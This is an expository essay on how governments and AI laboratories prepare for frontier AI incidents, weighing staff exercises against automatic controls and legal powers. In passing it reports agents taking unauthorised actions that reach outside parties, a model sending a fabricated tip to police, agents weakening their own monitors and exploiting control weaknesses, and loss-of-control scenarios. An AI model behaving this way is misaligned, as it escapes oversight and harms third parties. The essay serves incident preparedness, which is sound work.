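# Trained Staff and Exercises for Responding to Frontier AI Incidents

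## AI incidents, the bodies that respond to them, and the kinds of exercise

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. Someone may have used the system to hurt others, the system may have malfunctioned, or an AI agent (a program that takes actions on its own to pursue a goal) may have done something nobody asked it to do. Frontier AI laboratories (the companies that build the most capable models) and the governments that oversee them are setting up incident response bodies. These teams or agencies detect or contain incidents, or coordinate others who do.

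Some people think these bodies most need trained staff who have practised before a crisis. Others would spend first on written plans, technical controls that stop an agent without waiting for a person, or settling who has the authority to give orders. AI incidents are few and recent, so much of the evidence comes from fields with a longer record of emergencies, such as medicine, aviation, nuclear power and disaster response.

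A hypothetical case makes the disagreement easier to follow. At two in the morning, an engineer at an AI laboratory calls the duty officer at a government response body to report that agents in a test are reaching machines outside their test environment. The engineer does not know why. The officer has to classify the event, notify the right people, reach someone with the authority to order containment, and preserve the evidence until morning.

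### What counts as an incident

Terms in this field are not yet settled. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed two categories of AI incident. In the first, an attacker compromises the AI system itself, for instance by stealing a model, corrupting its training data, or planting hostile instructions in text that the model reads (prompt injection). In the second, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. This broad category includes both a state running cyber operations through a model and a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

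The duty officer's case belongs to a narrower class, which *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines. The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this set of ten voluntary practices in October 2026. The title uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of September 29, 2026 required federal agencies to replace the older term, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains.

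The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. Those limits can be implicit, so an agent can breach one that nobody wrote down. The agencies count breaches during development, evaluation or use, whether or not they affect anyone outside. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed.

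A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. A plausible example is an agent that finds an unsecured way out of its test environment but finishes its task without using it.

US law has an older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), repeats. It covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or security rules. The system is the target in this definition, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both kinds of incident, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's server.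 But NIST, NSA and CISA also give examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain, such as unauthorised payments and unauthorised movement of physical machinery.

At two in the morning the officer cannot apply these definitions cleanly. Whether the event counts as a control incident depends on why the agents left the test environment, and it does not count if they were following an instruction planted on a web page. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot, and adds that the organisations whose systems agents have hit are not the document's stated audience. He sells security to such organisations, but his complaint about the definition has some force. Cutting off the agents' access is urgent in either case, which is a good reason to let an officer act before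 she has classified the event.

Deciding how far up to take an incident is a separate step. Response bodies use escalation thresholds for this, which are conditions agreed in advance for moving an incident to a higher level of authority or urgency. The three agencies list severity scores for incidents among their areas for future work, so for now each body has to set its own thresholds.

### Reporting an incident and responding to one

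The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier AI developers, distinguished incident reporting from incident response in slides for the same NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It happens after the incident, within a fixed window, and lets the authority oversee the industry. The information usually flows one way, from company to government. Incident response means containing the incident, limiting the damage and recovering. It starts as soon as someone identifies the problem, and it requires information to flow in several directions at once.

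The Forum warned governments not to assume that a duty to report incidents can replace the ability to respond to them. A laboratory could file a complete and accurate report on time about agents that ran for three days because nobody knew who was allowed to stop them. The Forum has an interest here, since it represents companies that would have to do the reporting and also warned against deadlines too short for proper analysis, but its distinction between reporting and responding is still valid.

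NIST, NSA and CISA arrange their ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Preparation covers technical limits on what agents can reach and the readiness of staff. A summary in The National Law Review describes the other four stages. To detect trouble, operators monitor the agents' reasoning and outputs, along with the machines and networks they run on, and plant "canaries", tripwires that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. To respond, they shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agents obtained, and preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), logs and the actions that the controls rejected. To recover, they rebuild from versions known to be clean and check that the strengthened controls would now catch the incident, for instance by replaying it. They report the incident to affected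 parties, government and, where appropriate, the public.

The stages overlap in practice. A company whose server the agents have entered needs to hear about it during the response, long before recovery is complete. Nelson and colleagues note that ten or fifteen years ago, most cyber incidents were over within a day or two, and a separate team could handle them in an orderly cycle. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, they write, so responders need to share lessons before it ends.

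Some of the steps can also interfere with each other. An engineer who wipes and rebuilds a compromised environment may destroy the only record of what the agents did there. That record is hard to reconstruct with AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that a model may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the event. Participants also doubted that isolating a single machine would contain an agent with access to many tools and connected services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. If that is right, part of the containment has to be automatic, and the officer's job shifts towards checking that it worked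 and deciding what else to stop.

### Who responds

The laboratory's own staff have direct access to its systems, so they can stop a run or copy a log, which an official on the telephone generally cannot do. Even within one company, several groups share the work. Nelson and colleagues distinguish incident handlers, who verify what has happened, collect evidence and limit the damage, from leaders, who may have authority over drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. Lawyers, press officers, engineers and outside contractors also have roles.

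In government, a technical institute supplies people who understand the models. In the United States, this is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests frontier models and helped write the October practices. Staff at cyber agencies such as CISA and the NSA understand networks and intruders, and know the owners of critical infrastructure. Some offices mainly receive reports and may have nobody who can contain an incident. An agency can have more than one role. CISA also receives legally required reports of cybersecurity incidents, while the October document invites laboratories to report control incidents and near-misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA. Legal duties differ between these bodies.

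If an incident grows into a national emergency, it reaches ministers. In Britain, they meet with senior officials in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR), which are used for emergencies of every kind. People at this level need only enough technical detail to make a decision.

A response can fail because these bodies coordinate poorly, even when each does its own part competently. The FedScoop opinion article *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes an imagined exercise similar to the duty officer's night. A security team spots an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account. The manager who can approve it first wants to know how that would affect operations. Meanwhile, the notice sent to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs to act.

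### Plans, playbooks and checklists

All these bodies prepare documents in advance, which differ in how much they leave to the reader. A plan sets out in general terms who does what in an incident and who may make decisions. It is usually based on a policy, which, according to Nelson and colleagues, covers, among other things, which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. A playbook is a sequence of steps and roles for one kind of incident. Nobody can write a playbook for every possible situation, so NIST suggests covering the most common types of incident, along with procedures that someone may need urgently. A checklist is shorter still and reminds people who already know the job of steps that are easy to skip.

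The plan might allow the duty officer to wake the laboratory's head of security, but allow only him to order a shutdown. Under the playbook for agents outside their test environment, she would ask whether they are still running and have the logs copied before anyone rebuilds a machine. A six-line checklist on her desk might end with "evidence preserved?". Any of the three can be wrong without anyone noticing. For example, the head of security might have changed jobs, leaving his old number in the plan.

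### Kinds of exercise

Exercises are one way to find that out before a real incident. Much of their vocabulary comes from civil emergency planning, and *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives the standard types.

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario and the participants say what they would do. A duty officer, for example, would say "I would call the laboratory" but would not make the call. In the basic version, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, new messages change the scenario during the exercise. FEMA also lists games, in which two or more teams, often competing, make decisions under set rules.

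In a drill, people actually carry out a single task. For example, the officer calls the laboratory's night number to see who answers, or the laboratory's engineers stop a harmless test run while someone times them. In describing drills, FEMA assumes that a procedure already exists and that staff know it.

Staff in a functional exercise do their real jobs in real time but only simulate moving people and equipment. The officer would sit at her own desk with her own contact list while people in another room played the laboratory, the press and a minister's office. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations actually deploy people and equipment, under conditions meant to be as stressful as a real incident. The two types are harder to tell apart for AI than for a flood or a train crash, because there may be little to send to the scene. A full-scale AI exercise would probably involve a laboratory,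 a cloud provider and one or more agencies acting on working systems at the same time.

Controllers run the exercise from a list of scripted events and release injects, new pieces of information that force a decision. An inject for the officer might be a call at 2:40 from a hospital whose server the agents have entered. Planners also choose how closely the exercise follows the script. According to Ready Scotland, a fully scripted exercise can test specific points thoroughly but may not show whether a plan copes with the unexpected. It says free play, in which participants' decisions drive events, can miss whole parts of the plan that needed checking.

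Evaluators watch the exercise, record what participants do, and compare it with the objectives. Their findings go into an after-action report, which describes what went well or badly. Under FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the American doctrine for running exercises, an improvement plan accompanies the report, and organisers are supposed to track each correction until it is made. The doctrine also recommends a series of increasingly difficult exercises over a single large event.

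### What an exercise is for

The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) tells planners to start by asking "what is the exercise for?" Exercises are commonly used to find problems in plans and arrangements, train people, or assess how well they perform. UK government guidance on business continuity calls these purposes validation, training and testing. Cash, an engineer who writes about rail emergencies, uses the same terms but reserves "testing" for procedures that are already well established. Usage varies, though. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) applies "testing" to computer systems, "exercising" to plans and "training" to personnel.

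Exercises need different designs depending on whether they are meant to discover problems, train staff or assess them. Planners who want to discover problems should hope for failure, and the Cabinet Office even says that an exercise which shows a perfect plan has wasted an opportunity. These planners pick awkward scenarios and stop to talk whenever something goes wrong. Trainers want repetition and prompt correction. When the officer forgets the evidence, a trainer reminds her, and next time she may remember. In an assessment, that reminder would ruin the result, because nobody would know whether she would have remembered on her own. Assessors need to fix the criteria beforehand, give no help, and keep conditions similar enough to compare teams or years. Partners also have to agree on what success means because, as FedScoop's contributor observes, one team may count an alert as a success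 where another requires containment.

An exercise built for one purpose can therefore be useless for another. Suppose the participants in a two-hour tabletop exercise discover that none of them knows who may order a laboratory to stop its AI agents. That discovery is valuable and took little time, but the exercise does not show that the officer could obtain the order in ten minutes at night, and it gives her no practice in doing so. A timed drill could show that she is quick and that the phone number works, but the planners would learn nothing from it about an incident the playbook doesn't cover. Readiness is the likelihood that a body will perform its tasks well enough and soon enough when an incident occurs, so a lively discussion is weak evidence of it.

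Staff need instruction as well as exercises. The Cabinet Office recommends that participants be trained in their roles, or at least briefed, before they take part. An officer who first opens the playbook during the exercise will spend much of it working out what her job is.

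## The case for trained staff and regular exercises

The argument for training and exercising staff before a crisis has five premises:

1. Serious AI incidents will happen however hard people try to prevent them.
2. What responders do in the first hours largely determines how much damage an incident causes.
3. A response brings together organisations that have not worked together before.
4. Acting together under pressure is a skill, and people cannot acquire it by reading a document.
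5. Serious incidents are too rare for staff to learn that skill on the job.

If all five are true, a response body that waits for its first serious incident will be learning its job while the damage spreads. Its staff need to practise beforehand, and exercises are the obvious way to do so. Supporters tend to defend only parts of this argument. Policy researchers mostly write about the likelihood of incidents, the shortage of time and the number of organisations involved, while people who work with cyber defence teams focus more on skill and the lack of chances to practise it.

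### Incidents despite prevention

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) starts its guidance on AI incident response from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It concludes that organisations should get better at detecting incidents and limiting the damage, as well as at preventing them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says more cautiously that "unforeseen events still may arise" even if a government can see what AI developers are doing and change its policies quickly. In cybersecurity, a speaker named Richards says bluntly, "You are going to get hit," in MeriTalk's account of advice from the CIA and CISA.

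However, Gruetzemacher (2026) complains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the literature on losing control of AI systems deals almost exclusively with prevention and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). His paper offers a framework for managing a catastrophe once it has begun.

By autumn 2026, documented incidents had shown that prevention sometimes fails. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluations, according to a TechRadar contributor's count. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. His wider tally, which includes other documented cases, is over 80. These counts don't show how often incidents will be serious. In one incident, a model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which is far less serious than the catastrophes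 Gruetzemacher has in mind.

### The first hours

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness* to look for points where the US government would fail to detect a threat, pass the information upwards or respond. In one, an AI company uses a new model to automate its own research. Progress accelerates until staff can no longer follow the model's work, and they lose control of the model. Within 48 hours of the first warning signs, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt the model's development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together.

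The weights matter because nobody can recall them once they are out. In another of the scenarios, a foreign state steals them, leaving the US government with few options. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) describe a similar point of no return in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They warn that containment may not work if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

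According to a FedScoop contributor, the FBI's new cyber strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying a partner from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. The contributor asks how quickly the organisation that receives such a warning can act on it.

This is a good reason to have someone competent on duty overnight, and an equally good reason to spend money on detection. TechRadar reports that the false tip to the police went undetected for 72 days, and even a well-practised duty officer cannot respond to an incident that nobody has noticed. For stolen or openly released weights, Wasil and colleagues recommend that governments put most of their effort into prevention. Trained responders are most useful when someone has noticed the problem and there is still time to limit it.

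### Organisations that have not worked together

The duty officer's phone call involves two organisations, and a larger incident would involve many more. CNAS thinks such an incident could affect critical infrastructure, the financial system and national defence at the same time. AI companies and compute providers (which run the data centres that models need) would probably be among the first to detect it. But CNAS observes that AI companies have little experience of dealing with government and are often unfamiliar with the sensitivities of critical infrastructure. CNAS wants agencies, companies and infrastructure operators to build "connective tissue" beforehand, meaning relationships, channels of communication and the ability to coordinate operations.

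A government can also fail to act on information it already has. Wasil and colleagues imagine a staffer who receives a worrying report about an AI system and does not know whom to tell, and a senior official who dismisses the report because a model that is good at AI research does not sound like a threat to national security. A contact list would solve the staffer's problem, but convincing the official is harder because somebody has to understand the danger well enough to explain it to him quickly.

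FedScoop's contributor argues that a partnership's readiness depends as much on such handoffs as on each organisation's technical abilities. She suggests that partners in a joint exercise record how long each decision took, whether containment stopped the intruder, how containment affected the protected service, and whether the recipients of evidence could use it. A named person would then correct each failure.

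Some supporters of AI preparedness draw an analogy with humanitarian aid. After a poorly coordinated response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, aid organisations adopted the cluster system, in which a designated agency leads the work in each sector, such as shelter, health or telecommunications. The agencies agree on these roles before a disaster, so they do not have to assign them during the response.

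The analogy gives good support for naming leaders in advance and keeping staff on call, but it supports exercises less directly. The cluster system mainly provides an agreed division of labour, which aid workers use in real disasters every year. Officials who respond to AI incidents could copy the division of labour, but they would still lack that practice.

### Practice under pressure

*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky for the news site CyberScoop about government cyber defence teams, makes the fullest case for practice itself. Its title comes from a military doctrine that soldiers should train under realistic conditions. Attackers use tactics that a plan's writers did not expect, so defenders have to adapt, and West and Gologorsky think teams learn to adapt through practice. They compare exercises to sports teams' practice matches and write that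 repetition builds "muscle memory and confidence". According to MeriTalk, Richards also lists muscle memory among the things to have ready, along with a response team, a plan and a named incident commander.

The duty officer's example makes the idea plausible. She may know from the plan that she has to preserve the evidence and wake the head of security, but she still has to decide which can wait, do both while the engineer is talking, and explain the problem in two sentences to an official who has just woken up. Even with a plan to follow, she will probably do this better the fifth time than the first.

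West and Gologorsky also doubt that leaders can learn much about how people will perform from credentials and course completions. They would measure the same skills in comparable exercises over time. In their example, an analyst completes a technical task with 50% accuracy in four hours on the first day, and a similar task with 75% accuracy in three hours on day 25. The analyst is hypothetical and works alone, so the example shows how to measure progress but is not evidence that teams improve.

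Exercises let staff practise for emergencies that they rarely face. Sandra Murphy, a regimental sergeant major in Ireland's Defence Forces, made this argument to a reporter during a NATO exercise. "When else are they going to get a chance to see this," she asked in The Irish Times' *'There is real pressure'* (2026), short of a real emergency? In the seven-day exercise, Cyber Coalition 2026, about 1,800 people from 34 countries defended virtual versions of their own countries from hackers. In Dublin, more than 90 people from the military, the National Cyber Security Centre, the health service, the electricity company ESB and the Massachusetts National Guard worked in one barracks, with lawyers on hand. One of the two Irish teams lost control of its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it, which it would not have been allowed to practise on the real grid.

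For frontier AI, this argument applies to some people more than others. If four laboratories disclosed about 30 incidents in four months, their staff are getting some practice with agents that break their limits. An official at a response body, or the managers of a hospital whose server the agents have entered, may never have handled such an incident. The argument is also stronger for the worst incidents than for ordinary ones. It is hard to say how well small incidents prepare staff for a large one. Staff might learn to stop agents quickly, or to expect that incidents end well.

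### What the proposals would set up

Wasil and colleagues make the most complete proposal. They want at least one government hotline whose staff are trained to recognise an AI emergency and pass the report to the right people. In their scenario of runaway research, worried company employees do not know whom to contact, or in what circumstances anyone would take them seriously. The government could add trained people to the reporting lines that CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already run, or open a new one.

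Wasil and colleagues would also set up an AI emergency preparedness office. Its staff would forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in touch with AI companies, write plans, coordinate other agencies, and alert the president and national security advisers in an emergency. The proposal is based on the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which the government created after COVID-19. Wasil and colleagues want the new office to employ experts in risk management and emergency planning as well as AI, because people who can build an AI model do not necessarily know how to prepare for a disaster.

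Under the proposal, the office would write plans with flowcharts, contact details and agreed triggers for action. Staff would practise the plans in regular drills and then correct whatever had gone wrong. Tabletop exercises would also help agencies work out who is responsible for what. Wasil and colleagues point out that exercises are a weakness in American emergency preparedness generally. They cite FEMA's 2023 National Preparedness Report, which found significant gaps in training and exercises, as well as in planning and coordination.

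CNAS recommends regular tabletop exercises that include people from government, companies and nonprofits. It also calls for AI companies to help update CISA's playbooks and for a way to review incidents and learn from them. CNAS argues, partly on political grounds, that a single accident is less likely to cause a panic that sets American AI back by years if the government has a "well-practiced" response.

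Writing for RAND, Somani and colleagues advise AI developers to write clear protocols for escalating an incident and to hold regular training exercises to make sure the protocols work. They found that the industry's published safety frameworks disagree on how to escalate risks, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An exercise might reveal that these thresholds are missing, but staff cannot practise applying them until someone sets them.

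Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) applies these phases to AI and puts exercises in the last one. After an incident, a company would investigate what went wrong without blaming individuals, and update its safety policies. AI companies, compute providers and government agencies would then run regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near-misses, so that staff remember the protocols and the lessons. Using a real incident makes the scenario more credible, because planners know how events unfolded. The risk is that staff learn to handle similar incidents but are unprepared for new kinds.

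Exercises are a small part of that paper. Zhang and colleagues mainly want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to taking particular precautions if their models reach dangerous levels of capability. In their comparison with fire, they focus more on fire-resistant building codes than on fire escapes.

US agencies have since included drills in official guidance. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills among the preparations in the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October.

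### Evidence that responding is a skill

These proposals give different reasons for holding exercises, and most would still be good reasons if joint action were not a skill. Somani and colleagues want to check that protocols work. CNAS wants responders from different organisations to be better connected, and Zhang and colleagues want them to remember past incidents. Wasil and colleagues hope that drills will confirm that procedures function, reveal weak points and give staff realistic training, and only the training depends on skill. Even the main finding that West and Gologorsky report from exercises is that the documented workflow left out some of the people responders needed to reach, which could be corrected quickly without making anyone better at the job.

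When West and Gologorsky do argue that people need practice, they rely on analogies with soldiers and athletes. Athletes repeat the same movements thousands of times, see the results immediately, and play every match under the same rules. A response body might hold only two exercises a year, each with a scenario that will never recur. Soldiers are a better comparison because they also work in teams and face opponents who surprise them, but they spend far more of their working time training than a duty officer is likely to.

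Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, explains good responses differently. He told the May NIST workshop in his slides that teams that respond well did the governance work earlier, "when it was boring", and "aren't faster". By governance work he means listing the accounts and keys that an AI system uses, mapping where its data goes, documenting how it fails, and working out what the team could isolate without breaking everything else. If Saul is right, a duty officer's success may depend more on her colleagues' earlier preparation than on her own practice.

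For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank ways of improving AI security. They ranked "incident response frameworks and playbooks" third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. This result supports writing response plans at least as much as it supports having staff practise them.

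Better evidence would have to separate the officer's skill from the quality of her plan. Researchers could give one group of duty officers a plan to read and have a second group practise the same plan in several exercises. A third group would read a version that the planners had corrected after those exercises, but would not practise. All three groups would then face an unfamiliar scenario, and evaluators who did not know which group each officer belonged to would time the officers' decisions and judge the results.

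If the second group did best, practice itself would have helped. If the third group did just as well, exercises would still be worth holding, but mainly to find mistakes in plans. A few people could then take part on everyone else's behalf, and a government would have much less reason to train every officer on the rota. If the second group did better only when the scenario resembled the ones it had practised, its officers would have learned set responses to those scenarios.

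The claim that this is a *joint* skill needs its own test. Researchers could compare teams that had practised together with teams whose members had practised just as much, but with other people. If both groups did equally well, organisations could train their staff separately, which would be cheaper and make job changes less disruptive. The researchers would also need to retest both groups some months later, because a real incident may happen long after the last exercise.

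Experiments of this kind would not show whether exercises improve the response to real emergencies. To find out, researchers would have to compare organisations that had run exercises with similar ones that had not, and measure how quickly each contained an incident and how much harm the incident caused. An organisation that pays for exercises probably also pays for better monitoring and more experienced staff, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of exercises.

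## The case for putting other preparations first

Even if exercises make staff better at responding, there are four main reasons for a response body to spend its money on other preparations first. AI agents may act too fast for people to stop them. Staff may lack the powers and information that exercises would train them to use. Practice may make an organisation overconfident. Officials who expect an emergency may claim powers they do not need.

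### Agents may act faster than people

The first reason for automatic containment is a warning from participants at NIST's May workshop that agents may fail faster than people can react. More than 400 people attended, and NIST summarised what it learned from them in an internal report, IR 8621, which it announced in November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The warning was a judgement rather than a measurement, but simple arithmetic supports it.

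Agents can do damage until staff detect them, decide what to do, and do it. Suppose an engineer at a laboratory notices the agents after 30 minutes, the duty officer needs 20 minutes to find someone who can order a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 5 minutes. If practice halves the officer's time, the total falls only from 55 minutes to 45. A control that stops the agents as soon as they trigger a tripwire could reduce it to seconds.

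Trading firms had this problem before AI laboratories did. On August 1, 2012, a faulty order router at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. That is roughly 1,500 orders a second. The firm kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the fault, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight had a tool for monitoring risk, but had not set it up to stop orders when the firm exceeded its own limits.

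It is hard to know whether better-practised staff would have stopped the router sooner. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), on the blog Kitchen Soap, warns against treating the regulator's account as a post-mortem, and Knight agreed to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* without admitting or denying its main findings. But an automatic limit would have worked without anyone needing to understand the fault.

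An automatic stop worked in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. As the price of a widely traded futures contract fell rapidly, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, too short a time for a duty officer to call anyone. Selling pressure eased, buying interest increased, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

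The best reply is that people still have to decide when an automatic control should act, authorize it to do so, and judge when to reverse it. Members of an advisory committee thought the exchange's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Operators of AI agents face the same kind of choice. NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to write a policy that sets out the intended response to each defined scenario, and to build a way to enforce it automatically. Before anyone restarts the agents, the operator should record its decision and the remaining risk it accepts, as The National Law Review explains.

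These choices are harder when stopping an agent also does damage. A false alarm that pauses trading for five seconds does little harm. Saul, the incident response manager at Amazon Web Services, describes harder cases in the abstract of his workshop talk in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Responders may have to choose between killing an agent mid-task, going back to an earlier version of the model, and isolating a store of documents that other systems depend on. If the agent is halfway through transferring a hospital's patient records, an automatic shutdown might leave them in a worse state than letting the agent work for another ten minutes. It makes sense to automate steps that are easy to undo and leave those that are hard to undo to people, who need to have thought about them beforehand.

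Automatic controls can also fail. The three agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, a risk that Knight's router did not pose. The TechRadar contributor says that agents have weakened their own monitors. Staff then have to notice that the agents are still running and stop them another way. If the automatic controls are good, staff will rarely need to do this, so they will get little practice from real incidents. Better automation therefore reduces the number of tasks to drill but makes it more important to drill those that remain.

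### Staff may have nothing to practise with

A drill assumes that staff could do what they are practising in a real incident. If no law allows anyone in government to order a laboratory to stop its AI agents, a duty officer who has rehearsed requesting that order still cannot get it. The October practices do not help her, because they are voluntary.

Escalation thresholds pose a similar problem. Until NIST, NSA and CISA write common severity scores, two laboratories could both report a "level 3" incident and mean different things. An officer who had practised with one laboratory's scale might misjudge a call from the other.

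Trained staff may be unable to get the information they need. ExecutiveGov reports that cloud providers, resellers and other vendors may control the technical records of an incident, so workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, a duty to notify customers of incidents, and commitments to supply evidence. A TechRadar contributor points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, and the company whose systems the agent acted on has only its own logs.

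Training can teach staff to ask for logs quickly, but sometimes no system kept any. In NIST's collection of abstracts, James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, says there that an investigation fails unless someone has captured, before the incident, what investigators would need to reproduce it.

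Organisations may also lack the technical means of containment. Lambros argues that responders have to limit what an agent has permission to do, not just cut off part of a network. For that, an organisation needs the list of accounts and keys that Saul recommends, and a quick way to revoke them. Many organisations are probably far from having either. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

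The reply is that exercises are a cheap way to find such gaps, and it is much better to find a missing contract clause in a tabletop exercise than during a real incident. Response bodies may also wait a long time if they put off exercises until everything is in place. MeriTalk reports that NIST's road map after the workshop includes new guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents but sets no deadlines for it. It also suggests using tabletop exercises to help decide which gaps matter most. Even Saul, who calls planning "the differentiator", wants companies to include machine learning engineers in tabletop exercises, because they know a model's history but may never have taken part in an incident response.

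Exercises can also help people choose between possible rules. Planners could run the same scenario twice, once with the laboratory's head of security deciding on a shutdown and once with a government agency deciding, and see where each decision stalls. Lawmakers would then know something about how a new power might work before they created it.

This reply is convincing for an organisation's first exercise but weaker for its fifth. Exercises on frontier AI have already exposed gaps of this kind, but people can also find some of them without simulating an emergency. Participants at the NIST workshop identified missing logs, unclear responsibilities and weak contracts through talks and group discussions. Someone with a budget still has to close each gap, and organisations have sometimes ignored what they learned from exercises.

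### Practice may reassure more than it protects

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for disasters that nobody really knew how to control, such as a huge oil spill at sea or a nuclear war, and called these plans "fantasy documents". He argued that planners made such disasters look manageable by treating them as larger versions of something familiar, such as a small spill close to shore. The plans did little to prepare anyone for the disasters, but they helped persuade the public and regulators that organisations had them under control.

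An exercise can make such a plan more persuasive. It needs a scenario that staff can finish in a day, and controllers who always know what the imaginary agents are doing. If a response body contains ten agents that escape from one test environment in an exercise, its managers can tell ministers that it has exercised its plan for rogue agents, even though a real incident might involve thousands of agents whose actions nobody can follow. A minister reassured by this may see no need to pay for better logs or an automatic stop.

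The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to think that real accidents will differ from rehearsed ones. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures in different parts combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators struggle to understand. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack to notice and correct it. For example, an engineer might revoke a credential that AI agents have stolen and unexpectedly stop a hospital's backup system that relied on it.

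Jackson applies this to advanced AI in his paper for RAND. Companies are putting agents that behave unpredictably and act quickly into systems that were already complex and tightly coupled, so he thinks we should expect "normal AI accidents" whatever precautions we take. This is an argument by analogy, and most of the incidents he lists, such as agents leaking information or deleting a company's code, were fairly small. Tight coupling also depends partly on design. The October practices include giving agents single-use computing infrastructure and restricting how agents communicate with one another. Both should make it harder for one failure to cause another.

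If Jackson is even partly right, though, planners cannot script the next serious accident. Rehearsing the accidents they can imagine probably still helps with some of the officer's tasks. Whatever the agents are doing, she has to reach the laboratory, find someone with authority, get the agents stopped and have the logs copied. She can do all of that without knowing the cause, so practice in one scenario should carry over to others. But practice may mislead her when she tries to work out the cause. After rehearsing three incidents caused by stolen credentials, she may be quicker to blame stolen credentials for a fourth, whether or not they caused it.

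Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need immediate, well-drilled responses under central control, because there is no time to improvise, while complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and depart from procedure. He doubted that an organisation could do both. A response body that trains its officers to follow the playbook quickly may therefore make them worse at noticing when the playbook is wrong.

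Supporters of exercises can reply that this is a reason to design them better. Planners could vary the cause between exercises while keeping the common tasks the same, and sometimes include an inject that makes the playbook's next step harmful. Evaluators would have to give credit to an officer who stopped to question that step. An exercise in which things go wrong also gives managers less to boast about, as long as they publish the result. This reasonably answers Clarke's complaint about false claims of control, but it only partly answers Perrow, because nobody can be sure that surprises written by a planner prepare people for ones that no planner thought of. Until somebody tests officers on scenarios unlike any they have practised, a body that has rehearsed five incidents can reasonably claim to be good only at the tasks those incidents share.

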